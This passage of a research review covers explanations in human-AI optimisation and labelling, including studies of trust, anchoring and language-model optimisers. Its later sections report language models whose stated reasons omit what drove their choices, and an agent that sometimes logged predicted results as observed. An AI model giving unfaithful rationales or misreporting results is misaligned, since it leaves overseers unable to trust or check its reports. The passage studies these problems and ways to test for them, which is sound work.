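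Even so, the formats could plausibly be about equally good at this task. The paper says all three gave the same information about how to tune the parameters. If people mainly needed the numbers, they could find three ranges as easily in a sentence as in a list. Real machines are harder, though, because they can have many more parameters. The paper mentions systems with more than 25 variables, and a paragraph containing 25 ranges would surely be worse than a table.

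Explanation formats may also differ in how they affect people when the advice is wrong. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants could switch from their own answer to an AI's, which came with a text explanation, a bar chart, highlighted words or no explanation. With text explanations, people without previous AI experience switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73.3% of cases) as when it was right (76.7%). People with experience switched in 36.9% of cases when it was wrong and 51.1% when it was right. The egg experiment could not have revealed such a problem, since two formats that work equally well with truthful advice may work very differently with bad advice.

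*Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), a study of software engineers, concludes that the format of explanations affects trust. The clearest difference was between full explanations attached to specific code changes and no explanations. This is closer to the egg experiment's comparison of some explanation with none, so the study contradicts the egg result less than it may seem to.

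In a setting closer to machine tuning, *Transparent and Adaptive AI for Human-Guided Decision Support* (Manai, 2026) compares a chat interface with a notebook for people choosing hyperparameters. The chat interface had higher average ratings on all five questions, and the gap was largest for comparing options (4.42 against 3.67 out of 5). Manai treats these ratings as indicative only, and they measure how people felt about the tool, not how well they chose.

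### What the ratings mean

The total trust score rose by only 2.6 points on a scale with a range of 76, and some of that rise has little to do with the explanations. The score includes people's familiarity with similar systems, which rose from 2.1 to 2.4 out of 5, and their general inclination to trust automation, which rose from 2.8 to 3.0. Anyone would feel more familiar with the machine after using it for several eggs.

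The evidence that perceived understanding improved is also mixed. The researchers' own two questions showed a clear improvement, but the average for the section on understanding and predictability in the trust questionnaire stayed at 3.3. People gave their ratings after each block, so in the second block they were judging a system that had just helped them succeed nearly twice as often. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that this success may have influenced the answers. An objective test, such as asking people what would happen if they raised the altitude, would have avoided this problem.

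It is also unclear whether participants should have trusted the system more. The recommendations in the second block were as flawed as those in the first, but the ranges beside them were accurate, so only more trust in the ranges would have been justified. The questionnaire measured trust in the system as a whole, and the researchers never varied the quality of its advice to test whether trust changed with it.

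The result for overall task load probably understates the improvement. The index averages six ratings, including how well people think they performed, and feeling successful normally lowers it. Here, however, the published averages match a simple mean in which better performance counts as more load. Participants rated their performance at 54.4 with explanations and 37.4 without, which offset most of the reductions in mental demand, effort and frustration. With the performance rating reversed, the index is 49.0 without explanations and 42.6 with them. This supports the paper's view that the explanations were no burden, although practice could also have made the second block feel easier.

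### Related studies in 2025 and 2026

No replication of the egg experiment seems to have appeared by December 2026. The closest later study tested an optimiser that suggests changes to draft hospital shift schedules. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) asked 16 nurses and ward managers to accept or decline six suggestions with reasons and six without. The order was random, which matters because one participant reported feeling a little more confident by the third task.

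People accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with reasons and 4.44 without. Their confidence and trust didn't change significantly either, although most of those who engaged with the reasons called them useful. Eye tracking showed that people spent a larger share of their time looking at the advice when it came with reasons, and a smaller share looking at the schedule. Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that the reasons reassured people and partly replaced checking.

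These reasons were phrases such as "reduction of overstaffing". They gave the purpose of a change but didn't supply a better one, whereas the egg explanations in effect did. We would expect this contrast if the ranges produced most of the effect in the egg experiment. It is weak evidence, though, because 16 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and the study didn't establish which suggestions deserved to be accepted. People could have accepted more of the good suggestions and fewer of the bad ones without changing the overall acceptance rate.

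The same participants had great trouble with uncertainty. Asked to find the day with the most uncertain forecast, many looked for the highest point of the shaded band around the forecast instead of its widest part, even with a note explaining how to read the band. Anyone using such a band to explain an exploratory proposal should test it on users first.

Designers who gave an optimiser written instructions were also hard to reassure. The system in *Cooperative Design Optimization through Natural Language Interaction* (2025) explained its parameter suggestions in words, but this didn't increase trust as the researchers had hoped. One possible reason they give is that some designers weren't sure how closely the system was following their instructions. The explanations may not have addressed that doubt.

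Industrial work has so far produced mostly tools and informal feedback. In *A Collaborative Bayesian Optimization Dashboard for Manufacturing Process Optimization*, Leyendecker, Kooli and colleagues (2026) set out 15 requirements for a display that explains proposals to process experts, and demonstrate such a display on a laser that removes material in very short pulses.

In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation*, Darm, Alpturk and colleagues (2026) explain why an optimiser's recommended pressure and speed for an ore-grinding machine have changed since an earlier operating point. In one example, the recommended pressure falls by 3 bar, because accepting a coarser product lowers it by 3.5 bar and coarser ore raises it by 0.5 bar. A language model turns these contributions into a short text. Three experts found the texts helpful,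 but they skipped the detailed breakdowns and looked for the recommendation first. They also preferred "165 bar" to "166.8 bar". Presentation mattered to them, at least as a preference, but a formal user study is still to come.

### A better egg experiment

A new version could keep the machine and the first block of three unexplained eggs. For the second block, it would randomly assign people to five groups:

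| Group | What participants see besides the recommendations | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Nothing | Measures improvement from practice alone |
| Filler | A text of similar length with no useful information | Measures the effect of merely seeing an explanation |
| Ranges | The ranges, without any reasons | Measures the value of the extra information |
| Reasons | Why the optimiser chose its values, without the ranges | Measures the value of insight into the optimiser |
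| Both | Ranges and reasons | Shows whether reasons help people use the ranges |

The filler group may not behave as one would guess, because an empty explanation can evidently put people off as well as reassure them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues found that fewer people followed the AI in a task about Eurovision songs when they received plausible but unfaithful explanations than when they received none.

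A real optimiser would have to make the recommendations and learn from each egg for the reasons to mean anything. Participants could then accept its proposal or choose their own setting. The formula gives the true result for any egg, so the researchers could simulate the rest of the search from both settings and work out which was better. Some proposals should be bad for a reason that the participant can discover but the surrogate can't, such as a cold egg's shell cracking in boiling water. Some of the ranges should also be wrong, to test whether people notice and whether their trust falls when it should.

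Two other studies offer better measures than a rating of one's own understanding. In *xInv* (2025), 50 people rated how well a text description matched pictures of the optimisation run it described and pictures of a different run. They gave the correct run higher ratings, so the texts contained information about it. The egg experiment could similarly ask participants to match explanations to proposals. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measured trust by letting people choose whether they or the AI should estimate a house price.

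With about 175 people in each group, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting a 10-point difference in success rates. Showing that chart, rules and text differ by less than 10 points would require about the same number per format. The five groups would need 875 participants and cost a little over $3,200 at the original fee of $3.70 each.

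## Data labelling: explaining a learning system's questions to the people who answer them

A bakery that sells hundreds of cakes a day might install a camera to spot the ones unfit to sell. The camera relies on a classifier, a program that learns from photographs somebody has labelled "sell" or "don't sell". Labelling thousands of photographs is dull work, and active learning reduces the number that need labels. An active learning system fits the classifier to a few labelled photographs, uses it to predict labels for the rest, and asks the baker to label the photograph whose answer should improve the classifier most. It then refits the classifier with that answer and picks the next photograph.

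The most common way to choose the next photograph is uncertainty sampling. With two labels, the certainty of a prediction is the probability of the more likely label, and the program picks the photograph with the lowest certainty. If the probabilities of "sell" for three cakes are 97%, 20% and 52%, it asks about the third.

Bayesian optimisation runs in a similar loop, but its score usually rewards a good predicted result as well as uncertainty. Labelling has no result to maximise, and its goal is a classifier that will be accurate on tomorrow's cakes. Asking about a collapsed sponge is as useful as asking about a perfect one if the classifier is equally uncertain about both, so every question is exploration.

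When the optimiser proposed the hot, short bake, the baker could refuse it, but the tasters supplied the score. In labelling, the baker supplies the answer, so an explanation that sways the baker alters the data. The baker can override the program by skipping a question or, if the screen shows a predicted label, by contradicting that label. Most studies of explained labelling are about contradicting predictions.

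### Trust in a classifier that shows only its hardest cases

In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) point out that when a learner chooses informative questions, users see mainly the cases on which the classifier is uncertain and likely to be wrong. Showing the predicted labels too doesn't give users a fair picture, because a classifier that classifies 95% of all cakes correctly may misclassify half of those it queries. They therefore propose explanatory interactive learning, which shows the user the reasons for each prediction and lets the user correct those reasons.

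Their program, CAIPI, gets its explanations from LIME, the method the fusion researchers used alongside Shapley values. Suppose most of the good cakes in the bakery's photographs happen to be on a blue plate. CAIPI picks an uncertain photograph and predicts "sell". LIME tests how the prediction changes when parts of the photograph are missing, and the screen highlights the few parts that affect it most, including the plate. The baker agrees with the label but marks the plate as irrelevant. CAIPI makes several copies of the photograph with a different plate in each, labels them all "sell", and refits the classifier with them included, which weakens the link between the plate and the label.

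In CAIPI, the baker makes a correction like this only when the predicted label is right but the explanation is wrong. If the label is wrong, the baker just supplies the right one.

Real people took part in only one of the experiments, a questionnaire for 17 undergraduates. The researchers told them that a small black-and-white image counted as positive if its two top corners were white. The students then watched three training sessions with the same images and the same predictions, wrong in the first three rounds and right in the last two. One session had no explanations. In the other two, each explanation highlighted two pixels. By the fourth round these were the correct corners in one session, but they never settled on the corners in the other. The table shows how many students answered yes to each question:

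| Session | Does it now classify images correctly? | Has it learned the correct rule? | Would you like to check it on 10 random images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 11 | 6 | 14 |
| Explanations reach the correct rule | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Explanations stay wrong | 5 | 2 | 7 |

The wrong explanations had the largest effect. The students were right to be suspicious, since two correct predictions in a row can easily be luck. But the students could recognise a wrong explanation because they already knew the rule. A chemist who labels reactions because nobody knows the rule has less to check an explanation against. The sessions were also scripted, and the students neither labelled nor corrected anything.

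A random sample of cakes would be a simpler test of the bakery's classifier, and would measure its accuracy, which no explanation can do. But if the sample came from the same set of photographs, it wouldn't expose the classifier's reliance on the blue plate. An explanation could, and this is the best argument for showing explanations during labelling.

Teso and Kersting tested the corrections with simulated users who never made a mistake. In one test, they added a patch to each clothing picture. The patch's shade revealed the right label in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A neural network scored 48% on the test pictures without corrections and 82% with one corrected copy per training picture. This test involved no active learning, because the network trained on the whole dataset at once. In a test with active learning, on newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity,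 corrections steadily improved the explanations.

### Explaining the choice of question

CAIPI explains only the predictions that accompany its queries, although Teso and Kersting describe it as explaining the queries themselves. The explanation step uses the classifier, the photograph and the predicted label, but not the score used to select the photograph. CAIPI would give the same explanation for a photograph if it had picked that photograph at random.

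A year earlier, in *Interpretable Active Learning*, Phillips, Chang and Friedler (2017) had set out to explain the choice of questions to labellers who ask "why am I being asked these questions", particularly experts who need an expensive experiment for each answer. Their method also uses LIME, but applies it to the classifier's certainty score, so the explanation lists the features that make the classifier more or less certain about a case, whichever label it predicts.

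One example uses data on people arrested in Broward County, Florida, to predict who would be arrested again within two years. For a 34-year-old man with 21 prior offences, the explanation was that having more than 20 priors raised the classifier's certainty by 0.3 and being male lowered it by 0.04. The example shows the format clearly, but uncertainty sampling would have been unlikely to select this man because the classifier's certainty was 0.88.

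LIME has the same kind of problem with borderline cases as with the flat peak of an acquisition score. A small change in either direction makes the classifier more certain, so a straight line fitted to those changes could be almost level. Phillips and colleagues largely avoid this by dividing each numerical feature into up to eight ranges, so that the explanation compares values inside the case's range with values outside it.

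Readable features were harder to find. The chemistry data described 6,114 reactions using 274 attributes, and Phillips and colleagues concede that even experienced chemists have little intuition for some of the attributes. One explanation gave narrow ranges for two averages of electronegativity that measure almost the same thing.

Explaining a batch of questions together worked better. The program picked 20 reactions that the classifier was uncertain about for the same reasons, then summarised what varied among them: two similar organic molecules, several inorganic compounds, temperatures from 90 to 110 °C and times from 17 to 60 hours. A chemist can read this as a plan and judge whether this family of molecules is worth a week in the lab. Batches chosen this way are less varied, which may slow the classifier's learning.

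The same paper offers a way to check whether the questions concentrate on one group of people. It defines a group's uncertainty bias as

1 − (share of confident predictions in the group) / (share of confident predictions among everyone else)

A prediction counts as confident if its certainty is at or above the median. If 30% of the predictions for one group are confident and 60% of those for everyone else are, the bias is 0.5. In the Florida data, the bias against Black defendants remained considerable after 2,000 further questions, even though they were the largest group. A labeller who saw only one case at a time would be unlikely to notice this bias.

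Phillips and colleagues didn't test the explanations on chemists or anyone else, so they don't show whether telling people why a question is being asked helps them answer it better or decide better when to skip it.

### Thirty-six people teach an income classifier

*Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, by Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), reports a user study with a classifier that learned from participants' answers as they came in. The researchers recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and analysed results from 36 of them. Participants read profiles from a census dataset and judged whether each person earned more than $80,000 a year. They had 20 practice cases with the correct answers and could consult a page of income statistics throughout.

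Twelve people saw only the profiles, another 12 also saw the classifier's prediction, and the remaining 12 saw the prediction with a bar chart of the five features that contributed most to it. Each person taught two versions of the classifier in random order, answering 20 questions for each. The early version had learned from two labelled profiles and was right 50–55% of the time at the start. The late version had learned from another 200 correct labels and was right about 80% of the time.

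The trust, satisfaction and workload ratings below are as Ghai (2023) gives them in a dissertation, *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach*. Each cell gives the result for the early classifier, then the late one:

| Measure | Profile only | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in using the classifier (1–5) | 3.14; 3.00 | 3.83; 2.71 | 2.42; 2.99 |
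| Satisfaction (1–5) | 4.23; 4.18 | 3.69; 3.63 | 3.31; 3.35 |
| Mental workload (1–5) | 2.08; 2.25 | 2.71; 2.67 | 3.00; 3.14 |
| Labels that matched the prediction | 55%; 48% | 58%; 56% | 63%; 60% |
| Correct labels | 67%; 54% | 62%; 59% | 63%; 55% |

Only the people who saw explanations trusted the late classifier more than the early one. Their change in trust differed significantly from that of the profile-only group (p = 0.03). People who saw predictions alone trusted the late classifier less, by more than a point, even though it was better. This fits Teso and Kersting's argument that predictions on the hardest cases are a poor guide to a classifier's quality. The profile-only group never saw a prediction, and its ratings were near the middle of the scale, as one would expect from guessing.

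Ghai and colleagues call this trust calibration. The improvement came from lower trust in the bad classifier, since trust in the good one was practically the same as in the profile-only group. It is also unclear how much trust the late classifier deserved. About 76% of the people in this dataset earn less than the threshold, so a program that always answered "less" would have been almost as accurate.

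### Who was anchored, and who was annoyed

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. It is especially harmful with uncertainty sampling, because on the most uncertain cases the prediction is little better than chance. Ghai and colleagues found that adding an explanation to the prediction made the half of participants who had done better on the practice cases more accurate, and the weaker half less accurate. The weaker half also agreed with more wrong predictions. The researchers had expected explanations to help the people who knew least about the task.

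Explanations lowered satisfaction mainly among people with a low need for cognition, meaning those who get little enjoyment from effortful thinking. The explanations raised the workload mainly for people who knew something about AI, perhaps because they studied the charts more carefully. But the explanation group also had to rate every explanation, which may account for some of the extra work.

Splitting the 12 participants in half leaves about six per group, so one or two unusual people could produce any of these differences. The researchers also tested many combinations of conditions and personal traits and kept the significant ones, several with p-values of 0.04 or 0.05. The findings are plausible leads for a larger study rather than established effects.

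The anchoring had no measurable effect on the finished classifiers. In the late stage it could hardly have affected them, because 20 more labels changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points in any group. By then people were answering barely more than half of the questions correctly. It might have been most useful at that point to tell them that further answers would make little difference.

Participants in the explanation group also left 258 comments. Almost half were unusable. In 81 of the rest, the largest group, participants asked for a different weight on a feature, such as a little less for marital status. CAIPI couldn't use these requests because it only lets users mark a feature as irrelevant. But participants rated explanations of correct predictions higher than those of incorrect ones, so their ratings contained information that a better system might use.

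### The reason in the bar chart

The charts in this study answered "why this prediction?" and left "why this question?" unanswered. Yet the classifier was simple enough for one extra sentence to have answered both. It added up a contribution from each feature and a base value, which was strongly negative because most people earn less than $80,000:

s = base value + sum of the features' contributions

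probability of a high income = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

The probability is 50% when s is zero, so uncertainty sampling picks the profile whose contributions and base value add up to the total closest to zero. Suppose a person's occupation adds 1.2 and their education 0.5, while their marital status subtracts 0.2 and the base value is −1.6. The total is −0.1 and the probability is 47.5%. The chart would show what the classifier predicts and why, but the program chose this profile because the total is close to zero.

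Without that sentence, the chart could be confusing. One participant complained that "literally all of the information points to earning more than 80,000" when the prediction was the opposite, apparently because they had overlooked the bar for the base value. Telling people that the two sides nearly balance would also warn them not to give the prediction much weight, which might reduce the anchoring, though Ghai and colleagues didn't test this.

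### When a language model suggests the label

Language models can now label many kinds of text without training examples from the user, so people increasingly review suggested labels instead of labelling from scratch. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested the effect of such suggestions in a preregistered experiment with 410 people. Participants tagged quotations from community conversations in New York and Boston with themes such as health or safety. Some worked alone, and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1.

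People who saw suggestions adopted many of them, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. They were generally more confident but no faster. On the New York data, they averaged 66 to 91 seconds per quotation, compared with 54 for people working alone, though they also answered an extra question about the quality of the suggestions. Language models scored higher when the researchers used the assisted labels to evaluate them.

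This is much firmer evidence of anchoring among labellers than the income study provides, but the labellers saw suggestions without explanations, and the program didn't select the quotations for their uncertainty. The themes are also partly a matter of opinion, so a changed label isn't necessarily worse. Even so, a label influenced by a model is no longer an independent check on that model.

One precaution, which Ghai and colleagues suggested trying, is to show the model's answer only after the person has given theirs. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what a text reveals about its speaker, does this. The model's answers are still useful at that stage. An expert later reviewed examples chosen for disagreement over the labels. In those examples, the original annotators had often found only about half of the cases that deserved a label, and the model had caught some they missed.

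### Recent tests of explaining the question

A system can explain why it is asking a question before the person answers, without revealing its prediction. In the closest recent test of this idea, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), 12 people taught a simulated robot arm to carry a cup of coffee. The researchers gave them four goals: keep the cup upright, stay close to the table, stay away from a laptop, and stay away from a person. The robot had already learned from demonstrations that neglected one of these goals. Participants then chose the better movement in each of a series of pairs. In half of the conditions, a message named the neglected goal and asked them to focus on it.

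After ten questions, the robot had learned the goals significantly better with the messages than without them. Participants also found the questions easier and less demanding, although they didn't significantly prefer having the messages. One said it was easier to teach the robot after learning "what it was unclear about".

Better human judgement may not account for all of this gain. As the paper describes the method, when the robot gives the message, its learning program also assumes that people consider only the named goal, which changes how it interprets their answers and which pairs it shows. The message was also always correct, because the researchers told the program which goal the demonstrations had neglected. It gave participants an instruction as well as a reason, and some disliked concentrating on one goal. In simulations with a single neglected goal, the benefit faded after the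 first few questions because the answers contained no information about how to balance that goal against the others.

In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people the principle behind good questions. Their 144 participants had to choose the most informative test for finding a fault in an electrical circuit. If the fault is equally likely to be in any of eight locations, a test that splits them four and four yields one bit of information, the most a yes-or-no test can give, compared with 0.54 bits for a test that splits them one and seven.

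Explanations written by language models didn't significantly improve people's choices, even though a panel of three language models had rated such explanations above hand-written templates. Two of these three models had also written explanations for the study, so they were partly rating their own work. Short explanations by experts helped people who had started well, but this result comes from an exploratory subgroup analysis. The models date from early 2025, and newer ones may write better explanations, but the experiment is a good reason to test those explanations on people. It also suggests that labellers may need some help understanding what makes a question informative before a reason for asking a particular one makes sense.

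Other researchers give people more control over the questions. *DECODE* (2026) describes earlier systems that display the selection scores as visual cues and let people choose what to label. People's own choices can match or beat the algorithm's, especially early on, when the classifier has little data to base its scores on. A baker who knows that the camera often misclassifies chocolate cakes as burnt could see which photographs scored highest and still start with the chocolate cakes.

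The program may also have to choose who answers. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) argues that active learning should decide whether to ask a person or a language model, and which one. A labeller might then want to know why they were chosen, as well as why the example was. If the question is whether a joke is offensive, the reason may be that few people of the labeller's background have answered so far. In that case, the most helpful thing to tell the labeller is that their own opinion is wanted, even if it differs from everyone else's.

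## Language models that choose experiments and state their reasons

The explanations so far have come from calculations, such as Shapley values or rules fitted to a surrogate. A language model can give the baker a sentence that is easier to read, such as "B tests whether a hotter oven allows a shorter bake." Since 2025, researchers have built several optimisers in which a language model helps to choose the test and writes a reason like this one. The baker can understand the reason at once, but the model outputs it separately from the choice, and the reason may have had little to do with the choice.

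### Who makes the choice

How much a written reason can explain depends on what the language model did. In some systems, such as the ore-grinding system of Darm and colleagues, a numerical optimiser makes the choice and the language model only puts it into words. The reason for the choice is then in the optimiser's numbers, and anyone who has them can check the text against them.

In other systems, the optimiser draws up a shortlist and the language model picks from it. The acquisition scores explain why B is on the list, but not why the language model preferred it to the rest. A language model may also choose the setting directly, with or without consulting a surrogate, and then there may be no score to check its reason against.

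*Language-Based Bayesian Optimization Research Assistant (BORA)* (Cissé, Evangelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that switches between these arrangements during a single search. The user first describes the experiment, and the language model (GPT-4o mini in the paper's evaluation) uses that description to propose five settings to start with. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation then chooses the settings until the search stalls, meaning several tests in a row have failed to raise the best result by at least 5%.

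When the search stalls, BORA chooses its next step based on the surrogate's average uncertainty over 5,000 random settings. If this is more than 50% of the highest uncertainty recorded so far, the language model proposes settings of its own. If it is between 30% and 50% of that maximum, the optimiser proposes five candidates, the language model picks two, and BORA tests both. If it is below 30%, the optimiser continues without the language model.

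Whenever BORA's language model intervenes, it comments on the search and lists its hypotheses, each with a name, a rationale, a confidence level and a setting to test. BORA also computes a trust score for the language model from its last three interventions. An intervention that produces a new best result scores 1, and any other scores at most 0.5. The higher the trust score, the sooner the language model may intervene again. The score does not depend on the reasons, so it rises after a lucky result with a poor reason and falls after a sensible exploratory test with a bad result.

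### A comment on solar panels

One of the tasks was to find the settings that produce the most energy from a simulated solar installation in California on a January day. Cissé and colleagues print the language model's comment from iteration 51, when it had to pick two of the optimiser's five candidates:

| Setting | Tilt | Compass direction | Capacity | DC-to-AC ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best result so far | 66.86° | 183.07° | 20 kW | 1.00 |
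| First pick | 28.16° | 126.01° | 1.62 kW | 1.07 |
| Second pick | 30.14° | 129.57° | 2.79 kW | 1.31 |

In the comment, the language model first concludes that steep panels facing roughly south work best. It then picks two flatter ones facing south-east, because earlier tests had hardly covered such settings. It writes that the first "may reveal how lower tilt angles can still capture energy effectively". This is a reasonable argument for exploration, much like the one for the baker's hot, short bake.

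Both picks have too little capacity. The language model calls 1.62 kW "moderate" and 2.79 kW "increased", although both are near the bottom of the allowed range of 1 to 20 kW. Energy output is roughly proportional to capacity, so to match the best installation so far, the first pick would have to produce about 12 times as much per kilowatt, and the second about seven times as much. A change of angle is unlikely to achieve that. An engineer could reject both picks for this reason and test the flatter tilt at 20 kW instead.

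Neither rationale predicts how much energy the panels will produce, so no result could have counted against either. The comment also leaves out the other three candidates, so a reader can't tell whether the language model passed over a better one. The language model couldn't have relayed the optimiser's reasons, because its prompt contained the past results, its earlier comments and the candidates, but not the surrogate's predictions or the acquisition scores.

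A second printed comment, from a search for a mixture that produces hydrogen under light, is more convincing until it is checked against the data. The best mixture so far had produced 18.24 micromoles an hour, which the language model attributes to two ingredients, L-cysteine and a photocatalyst. But the next mixture in the data had the same amounts of both and produced only 14.81. It contained slightly more salt and half as much sodium hydroxide. The language model doesn't mention this, and all four of its new mixtures use the lower amount of sodium hydroxide. A chemist who read only the comment, without the table of results, would have no reason to ask about the sodium hydroxide.

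GPT-4o mini was a cheap model even in early 2025, and current models would probably avoid both mistakes. The examples still show that grounds for overriding a proposal lie more in the proposed values and past results than in the model's written explanation.

### What the benchmarks measured

Cissé and colleagues ran BORA on six tasks with 105 tests each and repeated every search ten times. The tasks were two mathematical functions, three simulators and a model fitted to data from 1,119 real hydrogen experiments. BORA had significantly lower cumulative regret than HypBO, which starts from regions an expert considers promising (p = 0.02). It also beat ColaBO, which starts from an expert's guess at the best setting, on five of the six tasks, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.20). In most of these comparisons, GPT-4o mini also supplied the expert input for HypBO and ColaBO.

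Some of BORA's advantage came from its opening guesses. On one mathematical function, whose best setting has every parameter equal to 1, the language model tended to start with obvious points such as all zeros, and the search almost always ended before the optimiser had done anything. When the language model was used alone on two of the tasks, it started well and then stalled.

Another team later tested BORA and got mixed results (Giroux, Guay Hottin and Bonizzato, 2026, *HAPBO*). With a newer language model, BORA had lower average regret than ordinary Bayesian optimisation on 40 machine-learning tuning tasks (0.0048 against 0.0092). It did slightly worse than the ordinary method on two practical problems where higher scores are better, scoring 0.737 against 0.766 for stimulating the motor cortex of rats and 4,859 against 4,878 for designing a solar plant.

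These results are for the whole system. None of the comparisons removed the written comments or showed them to a person, so it is unclear from these results whether the reasons were useful. Cissé and colleagues mention that users might in future be able to reinforce or override the language model's insights.

### Giving the language model more control

Yang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning BO*, also let the optimiser generate five candidates, but their language model picks three and gives hypotheses and confidence scores. They don't let it invent settings during the search, because it might remember the answers to published benchmarks or make up something unfounded. The paper's abstract reports a yield of 60.7% for one chemical reaction, against 25.2% for ordinary Bayesian optimisation. For the same reaction, the introduction reports initial yields of 66.1% and 21.6%, and final yields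 of 94.4% and 76.6%. By the introduction's figures, the advantage shrank from 44.5 percentage points to 17.8 during the search, so the language model's initial knowledge accounted for much of the advantage.

Reasoning BO also extracts notes from the language model's reasoning, has other software agents check them, and stores them for later rounds. BORA likewise includes its past comments in its prompts. A stated reason can therefore influence the next choice even if it didn't cause the choice it accompanied.

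A language model can also choose the formula instead of the setting. In *Adaptive Acquisition Selection for Bayesian Optimization with Large Language Models*, Ngo, Phan-Trong and colleagues (2026) gave a language model a summary of the search in each round and asked it to pick one of 12 acquisition functions and justify the choice. Over 50 problems, their system's average shortfall was 9.7% lower than that of the best single acquisition function. Even a true justification would explain only why the system used an exploratory formula. The baker would still need the scores to learn why that formula led to B.

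*Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) describes Sara, an agent that runs the whole search. Sara can ask a surrogate for predictions or proposals, change the allowed ranges, and accept, adjust or override the surrogate's proposals. With no information about the problem, it performed about as well as Ax, a standard optimisation package. It found good neural-network settings sooner when given a description of the task, though the final results were similar.

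Sara's instructions require it to state, before every test, what it believes and what it expects to learn. Brunzema and colleagues found that it sometimes ran several tests in a loop anyway, without stopping to reason about each. In early trials it also occasionally recorded a predicted result as if it had observed it, so the team explicitly prohibited this. Someone supervising such an agent should check for this before reading any rationale.

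*Agentic Calibration of Grey-Box Simulation Models* (Gómez-Guillén, Díaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model without a surrogate. The language model adjusted ten probabilities in a simulation of anal cancer, each the chance that a precancerous lesion regresses in one age group, until the simulated number of cancers matched real data. It used 16 simulations, while a Bayesian optimiser used 110. Its median error was about 27 times lower than the optimiser's without clinical constraints and slightly higher with them.

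They argue that the written rationales make the search auditable, which matters when a regulator has to approve the result. An auditor can check whether a rationale fits the errors it refers to. But the experiments measured only error, time and the number of simulations, so they did not test whether the rationales were the real basis for the guesses. Without the constraints, the best-fitting probabilities matched the cancer figures but jumped up and down between neighbouring age groups. This makes little clinical sense, and a clinician could object to it without reading the rationale.

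### Why a stated reason may not be the cause

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and each piece depends on the prompt and on what it has already written. Its choice of experiment may depend on the order in which the candidates are listed or on a recipe in its training data. When it then has to give a reason, it writes text that plausibly fits the choice. That text may describe what determined the choice, but nothing in the process guarantees that it does.

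The order of the output matters too. Ngo and colleagues require the language model to name the acquisition function first and justify it afterwards, so the justification can't affect the choice unless the model has reasoned beforehand. BORA's format puts the rationale before the setting, which could let the rationale affect the choice, but both rationales in the solar example begin with the exact values of the pick, so the language model had already settled on it.

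Requiring an explanation can also change the choice. In *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025) had language models guide a search for genes that affect a cell in a particular way, with and without written reflections and plans. Over five datasets, writing reflections and plans increased the number of relevant genes found by 19% with the small model Llama 3.1 8B but reduced it by 8% with Claude 4 Sonnet. The text evidently affects the model's choices, but it may not explain them accurately.

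### Testing a stated reason

The most direct test of a stated reason is to change the factor it names. Suppose a language model picks B "because the cooler bakes have been disappointing". The baker's software could raise the scores of the cooler bakes in the prompt and ask again. Language models' answers vary from run to run, so the software would need to repeat both versions, perhaps 20 times each. If the model picks B 16 times with the true scores and 15 times with the altered ones, the disappointing bakes probably had little effect on the choice. If moving B from the top of the list to the bottom cuts the number to four, B's position affected the choice and the stated reason left that out.

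This test can mislead in two ways. The altered scores may contradict something else in the prompt, and if a choice has several sufficient reasons, removing any one of them will not change it.

Another way to test a rationale is to have readers use it to predict the language model's next choice from a new shortlist. They should be able to do this if the rationale describes how the model chooses. With five candidates, random guessing succeeds 20% of the time, but readers may do better just by looking at the past results. The fair comparison is therefore with readers who see everything except the rationale.

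If there is a surrogate, software can also compare the stated reason with the surrogate's numbers. "B should give a better cake than A" contradicts predicted means of 64 for B and 70 for A, while "we know little about hot, short bakes" agrees with uncertainties of 6 for B and 2 for A. This check is complete if the optimiser made the choice. If the language model made it, agreement shows only that the reason is true, because the model may never have used those numbers. Sara's log helps because it records every request to the surrogate. For example, if the agent justifies an override by calling the surrogate unreliable, a supervisor can see whether it ran the diagnostics.

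### What the studies found

General tests of faithfulness show that models' stated reasoning often omits what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

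Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), asked models reversed pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and then the opposite. They measured how often models systematically gave the same answer to both and made up facts to support it. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o mini, the model in BORA, and about 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the main model that Ngo and colleagues used. Models with more extensive reasoning had even lower rates. All of these models are now old, and the questions were not about choosing experiments.

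Gupta and colleagues came closer to the present question by testing whether language models use experimental results at all. An existing agent chose 128 genes in each of five rounds. In one version, the researchers shuffled the results, so that the agent saw real measurements attached to the wrong genes. The table shows the relevant genes found, averaged over the five datasets:

| Language model | True results | Shuffled results |
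|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 39.1 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 27.8 | 30.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 |

The agents did no worse with false feedback than with true feedback, so the true feedback had evidently not helped them. Their success came from what they already knew about genes, and a rationale such as "the last round points to this pathway" would have explained it poorly. However, the researchers counted successes, not changes in the agents' choices, so the feedback may have changed which genes the agents picked without improving the picks.

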